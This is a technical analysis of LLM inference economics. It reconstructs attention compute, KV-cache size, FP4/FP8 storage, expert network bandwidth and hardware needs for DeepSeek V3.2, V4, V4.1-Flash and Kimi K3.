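DeepSeek avoided most of this arithmetic in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) by adding a small indexer to every layer. The indexer scores how relevant each earlier token is to the new one and selects the top 2,048. The main attention heads attend only to those.

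Hugging Face's documentation page *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists 64 indexer heads of 128 numbers each. Scoring one context token therefore takes 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 FLOP per layer, or about 1 million over 61 layers. The scoring runs in FP8, which is faster than BF16.

This saves arithmetic and cache reads but not memory, because V3.2 keeps V3's whole cache and adds a 128-number key per token and layer for the indexer. The computation needed for scoring still grows with context length, and *IndexCache* (2026), a paper on sharing the indexer's results between layers, identifies it as a significant part of the attention computation at long contexts.

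### Compressed sparse attention

V4 keeps the indexer but gives it a shorter list to search. About half of its layers use compressed sparse attention, which works as follows:

1. A learned matrix shortens each token's vector to 512 numbers.
2. For every group of four tokens, the chip takes a weighted average of eight short vectors, the group's own four and the four before them. The result is a single cache entry of 512 numbers, which all heads use as both key and value.
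3. The chip makes a 128-number entry for the indexer in the same way and stores it in FP4.
4. For each new token, the indexer scores all of its entries and keeps the best 1,024 in Pro or 512 in Flash.
5. The attention heads read the selected entries, along with uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens.

The 128-token window exists because a token cannot attend to the compressed entry of its own unfinished group, and because recent text usually matters most.

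Merging four tokens into one entry cuts the cache to a quarter of its size, so the indexer reads and scores a quarter as many entries. Selecting a fixed number of entries keeps the main attention arithmetic from growing with the context length. V4 also selects fewer entries than V3.2, which reduces the work for short and medium contexts.

### Heavily compressed attention

Most of the other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry, so a million tokens become about 7,800 entries. That is few enough to read in full, so these layers have no indexer, and every head reads all the entries plus the same 128-token window.

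Hugging Face's release-day blog post *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes Pro as two heavily compressed layers followed by 59 that alternate between indexed and heavily compressed. In Flash, the first two layers use only the window. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 indexed and 20 heavily compressed layers among the remaining 41. If Pro's alternation also begins with an indexed layer, Pro has 30 indexed and 31 heavily compressed layers.

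### Why DeepSeek counts in FP8 equivalents

V4's expert layers compute in FP8 and its indexer in FP4, while the attention heads presumably use BF16, as in V3. Operations in these formats take different amounts of time, so before adding them up, DeepSeek converts them all into the number of FP8 operations that would take the same time.

The V4 report does not give the conversion weights. In the report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek counts BF16, FP8 and FP4 operations as 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which is 2, 1 and 0.5 in FP8 equivalents. With these weights, the arithmetic for one output token has three parts:

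- activated parameters: 2 × activated parameters
- indexer: 2 × 64 × 128 × entries scored × indexed layers, halved in V4 for FP4
- attention over the cache: 2 × 4 × 512 × heads × entries read × layers, where the first 2 converts BF16 into FP8 equivalents. V3.2's entries also hold a 64-number position key, so 4 × 512 becomes 2 × (576 + 512).

The next table applies this to one layer of each kind at a million tokens of context. The two V4 columns are for Pro.

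| Per layer, at 1 million tokens | V3.2 | Compressed sparse | Heavily compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache per context token | 768 bytes | 160 bytes | 4.5 bytes |
| Cache read per output token | 129 MB | 17 MB | 4.6 MB |
| Attention arithmetic per output token, FP8 equivalents | 17.5 billion | 2.7 billion | 4.2 billion |

Heavy compression mainly saves memory. A heavily compressed layer stores 1/36 as much as a compressed sparse layer, but beyond about 260,000 tokens it needs more arithmetic than the sparse layer, because its attention heads process every entry in BF16 while the sparse layer's indexer scans in FP4.

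### Where attention overtakes the parameters

The same formulas give these figures for whole models, in billions of FP8-equivalent FLOP per output token. The shorter context is close to the average of 4,989 tokens in DeepSeek's February 2025 service.

| Model and context | Activated parameters | Indexer | Attention over the cache | Total | Relative to V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2, 5,000 tokens | 74.0 | 5.0 | 69.6 | 148.6 | 100% |
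| V4-Pro, 5,000 tokens | 98.0 | 0.3 | 20.8 | 119.1 | 80% |
| V4-Flash, 5,000 tokens | 26.0 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 30.7 | 21% |
| V3.2, 1 million tokens | 74.0 | 999.4 | 69.6 | 1,143.0 | 100% |
| V4-Pro, 1 million tokens | 98.0 | 61.4 | 147.2 | 306.6 | 27% |
| V4-Flash, 1 million tokens | 26.0 | 43.0 | 45.2 | 114.2 | 10% |

The last two rows reproduce DeepSeek's published 27% and 10%, so the formulas probably match the ones DeepSeek used.

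In V3.2, the indexer and the attention over the cache together need more arithmetic than the activated parameters once the context exceeds about 4,400 tokens. The threshold is about 260,000 tokens in V4-Flash and about 410,000 in V4-Pro. Up to a few tens of thousands of tokens, the number of activated parameters is therefore a fairly good guide to V4's arithmetic but a poor one to V3.2's.

These crossing points depend on the unit and on what one counts as the model's other work. The activated parameters include attention's weight matrices, and only about 28 billion of Pro's 49 billion are in the experts. Attention over the cache exceeds the work of the experts alone at about 190,000 tokens in Pro and 1,300 in V3.2. Measured in raw FLOP, V3.2's activated parameters would require more work than attention over the cache until 39,000 tokens.

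For V3.2, the figures apply to decode. DeepSeek processes short inputs for V3.2 in a different mode, similar to V3's cheaper prefill.

### Cache size and cache reads

Across all layers, the cache takes 4.9 KB per context token in Pro and 3.5 KB in Flash. DeepSeek says the V4 cache is about 2% of the size of a common grouped-query design with eight sets of keys and values in BF16. With Pro's 61 layers, that design would take 250 KB per token, and 2% of that is 5 KB, which agrees with Pro's 4.9 KB.

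The published ratios of 10% and 7% imply that V3.2's cache takes about 49 KB per token. V3.2's settings give 47 KB if the cache uses V4's mixed format, which stores most numbers in FP8 and those that encode position in BF16. If V3.2 keeps its main cache in BF16, as V3 did, the cache takes 78 KB per token and Pro's share falls from 10% to 6%. A provider that serves V3.2 with a BF16 cache would therefore save more memory by moving to Pro than DeepSeek's figure suggests.

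Memory reads fall even more than arithmetic. At a million tokens of context, V3.2 reads 7.9 GB of cache per output token, nearly all of it indexer keys, while Pro reads 0.64 GB and Flash 0.44 GB. On an H800, the reads take 2.4 ms for V3.2 and 0.19 ms for Pro, and the arithmetic takes 0.57 ms and 0.18 ms. The FLOP ratio of 27% therefore understates the saving on a chip that spends most of its time reading memory.

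Cache size also limits the batch. In the 144-chip layout from February 2025, each chip held 22 GB of weights, which left room for one V3.2 cache of a million tokens. The same layout would put about 30 GB of Pro's weights on each chip and leave room for ten of its caches, so the time spent reading weights would be spread over ten tokens. Including the cache, reading would take about 9 ms per token for V3.2 and about 1.1 ms for Pro, an eighth as much. Real services mix long and short contexts, which makes the batches larger for both models.

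The indexer still takes a substantial share of V4's time per token. *Spin* (Fu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used scores from earlier steps to predict which parts of the cache would score highly, and let the indexer skip the rest. Skipping 57% of the cache cut V4's median time between tokens by up to 13.6%. The largest saving implies that scoring took about a quarter of that time, or more if the prediction itself took any. Answers stayed close to their original quality even on a difficult long-context test, so V4 could read even less of its cache without a new model.

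### What FP4 weights save today

DeepSeek stores V4's expert weights in FP4 and most other parameters in FP8. Pro's experts, 384 in each of 61 layers, hold about 1,547 billion parameters, which take up 774 GB in FP4. The roughly 25 billion other parameters bring the total to about 800 GB, about half of what the model would need in FP8. Pro has 2.3 times as many parameters as V3.2 but needs only about 20% more memory than V3.2's 671 GB. Storing the experts in FP4 instead of FP8 saves about ten H100s' worth of memory per copy and halves the bytes the chips read to use them.

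FP4 weights don't save arithmetic time yet, because existing hardware multiplies them by FP8 data at the same peak speed as FP8 by FP8. The calculation above therefore counts Pro's 49 billion activated parameters at the full FP8 rate. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could multiply FP4 by FP8 a third more efficiently.

The indexer is different because both of its inputs are in FP4. A chip with FP4 arithmetic can run it at double speed, but the H100 and H800 lack it. On those chips, the requirement for Pro's indexer is twice the figure in the table, and Pro's total at a million tokens rises from 27% of V3.2's to 32%.

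During post-training, DeepSeek trained the models to tolerate the coarser format. The base models, released alongside the finished ones, use FP8 throughout and need twice the memory. An estimate of the chips that serve V4 should be based on the finished models. These have changed since April. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks* lists a production version from 13 August 2026 with 1.7 trillion parameters and an added module for speculative decoding.

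### How much network bandwidth the experts need

DeepSeek's published data on one day of V3 and R1 traffic suggested that the network took the largest share of decode time. In section 3.1 of the V4 report, DeepSeek calculates when the network stops being a bottleneck.

An expert in V4 has three weight matrices, each with h × d weights, where h is the length of a token's vector and d is the expert's internal width. Processing one token takes 2 FLOP per weight, or 6hd FLOP in total. Sending the token to the expert and the result back, in the same formats as V3, takes 3h bytes. The chip therefore does 6hd ÷ 3h = 2d FLOP per byte it moves. With Pro's d of 3,072, this is 6,144 FLOP per byte, so each GB/s of bandwidth is enough for 6.1 trillion FLOP per second.

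To run V4-Pro's experts at its FP8 peak of 2,000 trillion operations per second, an H800 would need about 326 GB/s of bandwidth. The links inside a server provide 400 GB/s, but the network card between servers provides only 50 GB/s, enough for about 15% of the peak. V3 and V4-Flash would need 488 GB/s because their experts are narrower, with a d of 2,048. Activating fewer experts also eases the load on the network. Pro sends each token to six experts per layer instead of eight, which comes to 7.9 MB per token over all layers, compared with V3's 10 MB. At 50 GB/s, that transfer still takes 0.16 ms, longer than the arithmetic and cache reads combined for one token of a 5,000-token request.

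DeepSeek overlaps part of this time with computation by splitting the experts into waves. While the chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the last. On Nvidia and Huawei chips, this ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as software that does not overlap the steps, and up to 1.96 times as fast where response time mattered most.

DeepSeek also found that communication took less time than computation within an expert layer, but it does not name the links it used. With an H800's 50 GB/s network card, that would be true only if the experts ran below about 15% of peak speed, which is plausible for small batches. DeepSeek advises chip makers to aim for the compute-to-bandwidth ratio of 6,144 and not to devote more silicon to bandwidth beyond that.

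### Keeping the cache on disk

At peak speed, one H100 takes about two minutes to compute the cache for a million-token prompt with V4-Pro, and more than five with V3.2. An AI agent that calls tools sends nearly the same long context again after each step, so storing the cache saves a provider a lot of computation. DeepSeek writes all of V4's compressed cache entries to disk, and when a later request repeats the context, the chips recompute only the last incomplete group of tokens.

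The 128-token windows complicate this. Their entries are uncompressed and every layer has them, so storing them for every token would take about eight times as much space as the compressed cache, although a returning request reads only the last 128. In section 3.5 of the report, DeepSeek describes three ways of handling them:

- It can store every window entry, which avoids recomputation but writes a great deal of data that nobody reads.
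- It can save the window at regular intervals and recompute the tokens after the last saved point.
- It can store no window entries and rebuild them by recomputing the end of the text. Each layer's window depends on the 128 tokens before it in the layer below, so this means 128 tokens for each layer, or 7,808 in Pro.

With a million-token prefix, recomputing 7,808 tokens takes little more than a second of H100 time at peak speed. If the prefix is shorter than 7,808 tokens, the method that stores no window entries saves no computation, because the chips process the entire prefix again. DeepSeek chooses among the three methods according to the deployment, but does not say which deployments use which method. The number of cached input tokens therefore does not show how much prefill work the chips avoided.

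## DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a cache of 890 bytes per token

On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which takes text and images as input and handles contexts of up to a million tokens. Its backbone has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash. An input token activates 8 billion of them and an output token 16 billion. The model therefore activates 1.4% of these parameters in prefill and 2.9% in decode, whereas V3 activated 5.5% in both.

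V4.1-Flash is larger than V4-Flash but needs less cache. It takes 890 bytes per context token, compared with 3,514 for V4-Flash, according to NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture*. V3 took about 70,000 as DeepSeek served it in February 2025. At 890 bytes per token, a million tokens of context fit into 890 MB, about 1% of an H100's memory. DeepSeek (2026) announced the model for AI agents, which resend the same long text at every step, and said it would replace V4-Flash and V4-Pro in its own service.

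### How input tokens skip half the layers

In prefill, a model needs a prediction only from the last input token. It processes the others only to cache their keys and values for later tokens. An ordinary transformer must still run them through every layer, because each layer computes a token's key and value from the output of the layer below.

DeepSeek's new design, the causal encoder-decoder, removes that dependence for half of the layers. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, calls the lower 20 of the 40 layers the encoder and the upper 20 the decoder. The chips compute the decoder's long-range cache directly from a token's vector as it leaves the encoder. An input token can therefore stop after 20 layers, because the chips can then write everything that later tokens will look up. Output tokens go through all 40 layers, because the model has to predict the next token from each of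 them. "Causal" means that tokens attend only to earlier tokens, unlike in the encoders of older translation models.

According to *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026), this design by itself saves only prefill work, not cache memory, since each decoder layer can still keep its own keys and values. The smaller cache comes from separate changes.

Each layer still attends to the latest 128 tokens in uncompressed form, through the windows that V4 introduced. A decoder layer makes these entries from its own vectors, so the end of the prompt has to go through the decoder as well. As in V4, an exact calculation would need 128 tokens for each layer, or 2,560 for the 20 decoder layers. DeepSeek runs only the last 128 tokens and accepts slightly different entries. It simulated this shortcut during post-training so that the model could adapt.

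LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) reports that the shortcut raised prefill throughput in SGLang, an open-source serving program, by a factor of 1.56 on eight H200s and 1.37 on four GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip. Each batch held eight prompts of 8,000 tokens. The layer count limits the speedup to a factor of about 1.9, because SGLang runs 21 layers on every token, including the first decoder layer, which also writes cache entries, and the other 19 only on the last 128. Halving the estimated number of prefill chips because half the parameters sit idle would therefore make the estimate too low.

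### Rebuilding the parameter counts

DeepSeek publishes the model's settings, which are enough to calculate all three headline figures. Each expert has three weight matrices of 5,120 by 2,304, or 35.4 million parameters in total. Each of the 40 layers has one shared expert and 384 others that the router chooses among. A token uses the shared expert and six of the other 384.

The attention matrices are small by comparison, at about 127 million parameters per layer. The query matrices, which take a token's vector from 5,120 numbers to 1,280 and then to 64 heads of 512, have 48.5 million. Combining the heads' results takes another 75.5 million, and the window entries take 2.6 million.

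| Part | Stored | Activated per output token | Activated per input token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35.4 million × 385 × 40 = 545 billion | 35.4 million × 7 × 40 = 9.9 billion | 35.4 million × 7 × 20 = 5.0 billion |
| Attention matrices | 127 million × 40 = 5.1 billion | 5.1 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Remainder | 1.9 billion | 1.0 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Published figure | 552 billion | 16 billion | 8 billion |

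The remainder is mostly the tables that turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into word scores at the end. The recipe page *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, from the open-source project vLLM, supports the expert count. It lists 557.2 billion expert parameters in the released files. The router's experts account for 543.6 billion of these by the calculation above. The other 13.6 billion equal 384 more experts of the same size, and the recipe lists 384 in a separate module for speculative decoding.

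V4.1-Flash activates 8 billion parameters per input token and 16 billion per output token, so its average depends on the mix of the two. On the day in February 2025 for which DeepSeek published traffic figures, it processed 266 billion uncached input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. With that mix, V4.1-Flash would activate an average of 11 billion parameters per token. With ten uncached input tokens for every output token, the average would be 8.7 billion. If a company publishes only a combined token count, outsiders have to guess where the average falls between 8 and 16 billion.

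### Four layers store the cache for forty

In V4, every layer with long-range attention stores its own cache entries. Neighbouring layers tend to look up similar things, so in V4.1-Flash most layers read entries that an earlier layer stored. DeepSeek fixes each layer's role in advance:

| Layers | Long-range cache | Search for relevant entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 encoder layers | None, window only | None |
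| 3 encoder layers | Store one entry per two tokens | Score all of their entries |
| 15 encoder layers | Read the entries of the last layer that stored some | Reuse that layer's selection |
| 1 decoder layer | Stores one entry per token | Scores all of its entries |
| 4 decoder layers | Read the entries of the first decoder layer | Score a shortlist |
| 15 decoder layers | Read the entries of the first decoder layer | Reuse the latest selection |

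As in V4, an indexer scores the entries and the attention heads read only the 512 with the highest scores. Every layer still forms its own query, so two layers can extract different information from the same 512 entries.

The decoder saves search time with a shortlist. The first decoder layer scores the whole context and picks the 2,048 best blocks of eight neighbouring positions. The four later layers that run their own search cover only those 16,384 positions, however long the context is. If the first layer leaves out a relevant passage, the layers above cannot find it, except in the encoder's entries that the text has already passed through. DeepSeek added the shortlist during post-training so that the model would learn under the same restriction it has in use.

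### Where the 890 bytes come from

DeepSeek publishes the total but not the calculation behind it. The calculation below is a reconstruction from the published settings, and it gives exactly the published total.

| Item | Calculation | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values of one entry | 512 numbers × ½ byte | 256 |
| Their scale factors | one byte per 16 numbers | 32 |
| Search key of one entry | 128 numbers × ½ byte | 64 |
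| Its scale factors | one byte per 32 numbers | 4 |
| One entry | 256 + 32 + 64 + 4 | 356 |
| Cache per token | (3 layers × ½ entry + 1 layer × 1 entry) × 356 | 890 |

An FP4 number can take only 16 values, so each small group of numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor that adjusts those values to the right range.

V4-Flash stores about 5.4 entries per context token, nearly all of them in its 21 indexed layers, which each keep one entry for every four tokens. V4.1-Flash stores 2.5 entries per token. The average entry also shrank from about 650 bytes to 356, mostly because the keys and values went from FP8 to FP4. The two changes contribute about equally to the fourfold reduction in cache size. V4.1-Flash merges fewer tokens into each entry than V4-Flash did, one or two instead of 4 or 128. It can keep this finer detail in a small cache because only four layers store entries. If all 38 layers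 with long-range attention stored their own, the cache would take 10.3 KB per token.

Storing keys and values in FP4 saves memory but doesn't reduce arithmetic, because the chip unpacks them into a finer format before the attention heads use them. DeepSeek included this rounding in post-training and reports only a marginal loss of quality. It kept the 128-token windows in FP8 because they were sensitive to coarser formats. The windows take a fixed 2.6 MB per request, as much as the long-range cache of about 3,000 tokens, so 890 bytes per token understates the memory short requests need.

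Real software can also use more than 890 bytes per token. On a group of four H200s, vLLM's recipe leaves 38.5 GiB for the cache on each chip, listed as enough for about 20 million tokens. That is about 2,070 bytes per token on each chip, more than twice DeepSeek's figure. The reason is probably wider number formats, since the recipe's settings for newer Nvidia chips store the keys and values in FP8. An outsider who assumes 890 bytes for every provider will overestimate how many requests fit in memory.

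Even at 2,070 bytes, the cache is much smaller than those of earlier models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a 437-fold reduction since DeepSeek's first model. A company blog post, three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026), reports a much larger reduction because it starts from 130 TB for a 2022 model. Most of that was a temporary table of attention scores, which a faster algorithm called FlashAttention made unnecessary, so 437 is the better measure of how much the cache itself has shrunk.

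### Arithmetic that hardly grows with the context

DeepSeek reports that the arithmetic for one output token grows by a quarter when the context goes from 4,000 tokens to a million. This can be checked with the formulas that reproduced V4's published ratios. V4.1-Flash's indexer has 32 heads, half as many as V4's. At a million tokens it scores 2.5 million entries in the layers that search everything and another 65,536 in the layers that use the shortlist.

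| Billions of FP8-equivalent FLOP per output token | Activated parameters | Search | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, 4,000 tokens | 26.0 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 30.6 |
| V4.1-Flash, 4,000 tokens | 32.0 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 38.5 |
| V4-Flash, 1 million tokens | 26.0 | 43.0 | 45.2 | 114.2 |
| V4.1-Flash, 1 million tokens | 32.0 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 48.9 |

The increase for V4.1-Flash is 27%, in line with DeepSeek's figure. DeepSeek's chart is in BF16 operations, which halves the totals to 19 and 24 billion. *더 강력하고 더 저렴해진 딥시크 V4.1 플래시*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, gives the charted values as 20 to 30 billion.

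V4.1-Flash activates more parameters per output token than V4-Flash, so it needs more arithmetic per output token in short contexts. Above about 115,000 tokens of context, it needs less. For each input token, the activated parameters take 16 billion FLOP in V4.1-Flash and 26 billion in V4-Flash, at any context length.

For V4.1-Flash, activated parameters are a good guide to decode arithmetic at every context length, since they account for 65% of it even at a million tokens, compared with 6% for V3.2.

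### What 196 billion lookup parameters need

The 552 billion parameters exclude two large lookup tables, a component DeepSeek calls Engram. The tables hold another 196 billion parameters, for a total of 748 billion. They are meant to let the model retrieve memorised facts and phrases without computing them.

The tables are at two of the encoder layers. For each token, the software takes the last two, three and four tokens of text and uses a fixed formula to turn each group into eight row numbers. A row holds 256 one-byte numbers, so the software reads 3 × 8 × 256 bytes per token from each table, or 12 KB from both, out of a total of 197 GB. The model then computes how much of the retrieved information to mix into the token's vector.

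These parameters therefore need memory capacity but almost no bandwidth, and the only arithmetic they require is the mixing step. They don't have to be in HBM. The row numbers depend only on the text, so software can fetch the rows from a server's ordinary memory before the chip needs them. LMSYS moved the tables out of the memory of four GB300s and gained 36% more room for the cache, with about the same decode speed. Scattered reads from such a large table can still be slow in ordinary memory unless the system is set up for them.

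An estimate of HBM from total parameters should leave out the tables if the provider keeps them in ordinary memory. The tables take up about 203 GB of the 511 GB in the released files. The other 308 GB, mostly experts in FP4, has to be in HBM.

### The cache on disk

The figure of 890 bytes per token is for the runtime cache, which sits in HBM while a request is active. The persistent cache, which DeepSeek keeps on SSDs for returning requests, shrank more, to about an eighth of its size in V4-Flash.

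*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains how DeepSeek handled V4's 128-token windows on disk, which the V4 report left open. DeepSeek saved the windows twice per turn, at the end of the prompt and at the end of the output, and kept them for more than 72 hours together with the compressed entries. With V4-Flash's settings, one saved window takes up about 3 MB, as much as the compressed cache of 900 tokens. Conversations with many short turns produce many saved windows, and the windows took up nearly half of the persistent cache.

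Most of that storage was wasted. Users return to the start of a long text hours or days later, but a saved window is useful only until the next turn of the same session, usually within minutes. V4.1-Flash no longer writes windows to disk, but keeps them for a few minutes in a shared pool made from 10% of each server's ordinary memory. The compressed entries stay on disk for at least 72 hours. Leaving out the windows roughly halves the persistent cache, and the smaller entries cut the rest to a quarter, leaving about an eighth of the original size.

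Some requests arrive after their window has expired. DeepSeek found that rebuilding the window exactly took too much compute in production, so the chips replay only the last 128 tokens of the stored text. The rebuilt entries differ a little from the originals because the first replayed token can read the long-range cache but has no window before it.

The difference can spread because the model uses the approximate state to compute cache entries for the tokens after the replay, and those entries are stored on disk for future requests. The same text can therefore produce slightly different entries depending on where the stored part ended. DeepSeek found that response quality declined very little.

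LMSYS tested the model with the decoder shortcut on and off, using problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. The model answered correctly in 453 of 480 attempts both times. This is weak evidence that the shortcut preserves accuracy on long contexts. AIME problems are usually a paragraph long, so the last 128 tokens cover most of the prompt and the shortcut has little left to approximate.

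Storing caches outside the chips is also becoming standard in open-source software. vLLM (2026) uses a memory pool spread across many machines for agent traffic, because the caches outgrow GPU memory. The serving code DeepSeek published in December 2026 does not include its storage system. A complete online service would need a separate cache system, according to the Taiwanese news report *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* (聯合新聞網).

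### Agents that reread long contexts

An agent's context grows with every file it reads and every command it runs. IT之家's Chinese technology news report *国产算力换挡提速* gives an average input of 98,000 tokens for DeepSeek's live V4.1-Flash traffic on one type of Huawei machine. That is about twenty times the average cache length in February 2025.

Suppose an agent has a context of 98,000 tokens, of which the last 1,000 are new. The table compares the size of its cache in three models. The loading time assumes a 50 GB/s network card.

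| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range cache for 98,000 tokens | 6.9 GB | 344 MB | 87 MB |
| Such requests in 10 GB of HBM | 1 | 29 | 111 |
| Time to load the cache from storage | 138 ms | 7 ms | 1.7 ms |

Without a stored cache, V4.1-Flash would have to process all 98,000 tokens again, which takes about a second on an H100 at peak speed. With a cache, it processes only the 1,000 new tokens and at most 128 replayed ones, which takes about 13 ms. A provider therefore saves about a second of H100 time at every agent step if it can keep the caches.

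A service that computes a trillion new tokens a day and keeps their cache entries for three days needs 2.7 petabytes of storage with V4.1-Flash, about 21 with V4-Flash, and 210 with V3's cache. DeepSeek's announcement invites inquiries about deployments of 2,000 GPUs "+ a storage cluster", so the company evidently treats storage as part of the hardware that a large service has to buy.

Reading tokens from the cache instead of recomputing them also makes token counts harder to interpret. The example agent's request is billed as 98,000 input tokens, but the chips compute at most 1,128 of them. Multiplying 98,000 by 8 billion activated parameters would overstate the prefill arithmetic by a factor of nearly 90. For agent traffic, the share of input tokens that come from the cache matters more than the activation ratio.

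### The hardware that a small cache does not save

The next table gives the minimum H800 time per output token at a context of 98,000 tokens, calculated with the method used earlier for DeepSeek's published day. It excludes the time to read weights, which depends on the batch.

| Work per output token | V3 | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic on activated parameters | 0.04 ms | 0.016 ms |
| Attention and search arithmetic | 1.67 ms | 0.005 ms |
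| Reading the cache | 2.09 ms | 0.009 ms |
| Network traffic to and from experts | 0.20 ms | 0.074 ms |

Cache and attention made up 94% of V3's total but very little of V4.1-Flash's. The network now takes about 70% of the remaining total because its traffic fell less than the other items did, from 10 MB per output token in V3 to 3.7 MB in V4.1-Flash. Replacing the H800's 50 GB/s network card with faster links would help this model more than faster arithmetic or memory. A provider can also keep the whole model inside one server, where the links are eight times as fast.

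The weights are the other large use of memory, at 308 GB of HBM per copy whether that copy serves one user or thousands. At 98,000 tokens of context, the caches take up more memory than the weights only above about 3,500 simultaneous requests. For V3, with 671 GB of weights, fewer than a hundred requests were enough. vLLM's recipe also lists weights and batch size as the limits on capacity.

A provider would need to batch about 10,500 requests per step for reading the weights to take as little time per token as reading the cache, 0.009 ms. With V4.1-Flash, the caches for that batch and one copy of the weights would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, whereas V3's caches alone would fill 900. The small cache makes very large batches possible at long contexts, but the provider still needs enough users to fill them.

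Speculative decoding adds arithmetic that is not included in the activated parameter count. V4.1-Flash has a small module, DSpark, that drafts five tokens at a time, and a scheduler decides how many to check depending on how busy the chips are. The benchmark settings in the recipe assume each pass yields about 3.5 tokens. If the backbone checks all five drafts together with one ordinary token, it processes six positions to produce those 3.5 tokens, so each output token takes as much arithmetic as 27 billion activated parameters would, not 16 billion. The extra work makes sense when the chips would otherwise wait for memory or the network.

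It is difficult to tell how much the smaller cache reduces quality, because DeepSeek changed the training data and the size of the model at the same time. In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1-Flash's base model scored 45.2 on LongBench-V2, a test of understanding long documents, compared with 44.7 for V4-Flash's base model and 51.5 for V4-Pro's. These scores reveal little about the FP4 cache or the shortlist, because both were introduced later, in post-training. The finished model, which has both, beat V4-Pro on most of DeepSeek's coding and agent benchmarks, including those that ran with a million-token context window. DeepSeek saw no systematic loss in its evaluations, but it warns that the approximate replay and wrong selections by the indexer could still reduce quality in cases it has not tested.

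## Kimi K3 and the fixed cost of a very large model

V4.1-Flash's weights take up 308 GB of fast memory however few people use the model. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, and they take up about 1,560 GB. According to the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), it was the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model activates 104 billion parameters for each token, or 3.7% of the total, and uses 16 of 896 experts.

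### Where the parameters are

K3 has 93 layers, and all but the first have experts. In each of those layers, the chip shortens a token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, sends it to 16 experts, adds up their results and expands the sum back to full length. Each of these experts has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or 33 million parameters in total. Two shared experts work on the full vector. These settings come from the model card on Hugging Face and are enough to calculate the totals.

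| Part | Stored | Activated per token | Size in the released files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 33.0 million × 896 × 92 = 2,723 billion | 33.0 million × 16 × 92 = 49 billion | 1,446 GB |
| Attention | 36 billion | 36 billion | 72 GB |
| Shared experts | 12 billion | 12 billion | 24 GB |
| Remainder | 9 billion | 7 billion | 18 GB |
| Total | 2,780 billion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB |

More than half of the activated parameters are outside the routed experts, in parts that every token uses. At half a byte each, all the model's parameters would take up 1.39 TB, but the released files take up 1.56 TB. The difference comes from the scale factors, which add one byte for every 32 expert weights, and from the parts outside the routed experts, which Moonshot left in a higher-precision format. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists these parts. The table assumes they are in BF16, which gives the published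 file size.

### A cache with a fixed part and a growing part

Only 24 layers use latent attention of the kind DeepSeek introduced. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, in which each head keeps a fixed-size table of 128 by 128 numbers instead of a growing list of keys and values. For each new token, the chip looks up the token's key in the table, then corrects the table so that the same key returns something closer to the token's value. A learned gate also fades the old contents.

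The cache of one request therefore has two parts:

- **Fixed:** 69 layers × 96 heads × 128 × 128 numbers × 4 bytes = 434 MB
- **Growing:** 24 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes = 27.6 KB per context token

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports the same sizes, 54 MB of fixed state on each of eight chips and about 27 KB per token. A request with a million tokens of context needs 28 GB. The same request would need about 105 GB if all 93 layers used latent attention, according to SGLang's *Kimi K3*.

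For the fixed part, the chip reads and rewrites the whole table for every output token. This moves 868 MB per token even in a short conversation, and a larger batch doesn't reduce that amount.

It also makes stored contexts larger. A provider can cut an ordinary cache off at any token and reuse the beginning, but it cannot recover an earlier version of the tables from a later one. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes saving a copy of the tables at the end of each prompt and, for example, every 32,000 tokens. Each copy takes up as much space as the growing cache does for 15,700 tokens.

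### The smallest installation

An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so K3's weights alone need twelve. Chips usually come in servers of eight, so the practical minimum is 16. vLLM also supports 16 B200s or a single server of eight B300s, where the model barely fits.

The next table shows how the number of H200s rises with batch size and context length, assuming the installation stores each cache once and needs no working memory. The 98,000-token context is the average that IT之家 reported for V4.1-Flash's agent traffic. The last two columns use the expert-reading formula with s = 56 and the H200's peak bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s.

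| Batch size | H200s, 5,000-token contexts | H200s, 98,000-token contexts | Weights read per output token | Chip time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 137 GB | 28 ms |
| 64 | 12 | 13 | 17 GB | 3.6 ms |
| 256 | 13 | 17 | 6.0 GB | 1.3 ms |
| 1,024 | 16 | 34 | 1.5 GB | 0.3 ms |

Real installations hold much less. A user reported on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page that they ran K3 on 16 H200s with SGLang. The weights took about 103 GB per chip, and the cache had room for 308,608 tokens, or three contexts of 98,000 tokens each.

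Much of the shortfall comes from copying the cache. With latent attention, all the heads share one cache, so software that divides the work by head has to put the whole cache on every chip. LMSYS instead gave each chip a share of the token positions, which requires one extra exchange between chips per latent attention layer. On eight GB300s, this raised the cache capacity from 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million. When LMSYS replayed recorded coding-agent sessions, the copied cache overflowed at 16 sessions and throughput fell sharply, while the divided cache supported 48 sessions at a total of 541 tokens per second.

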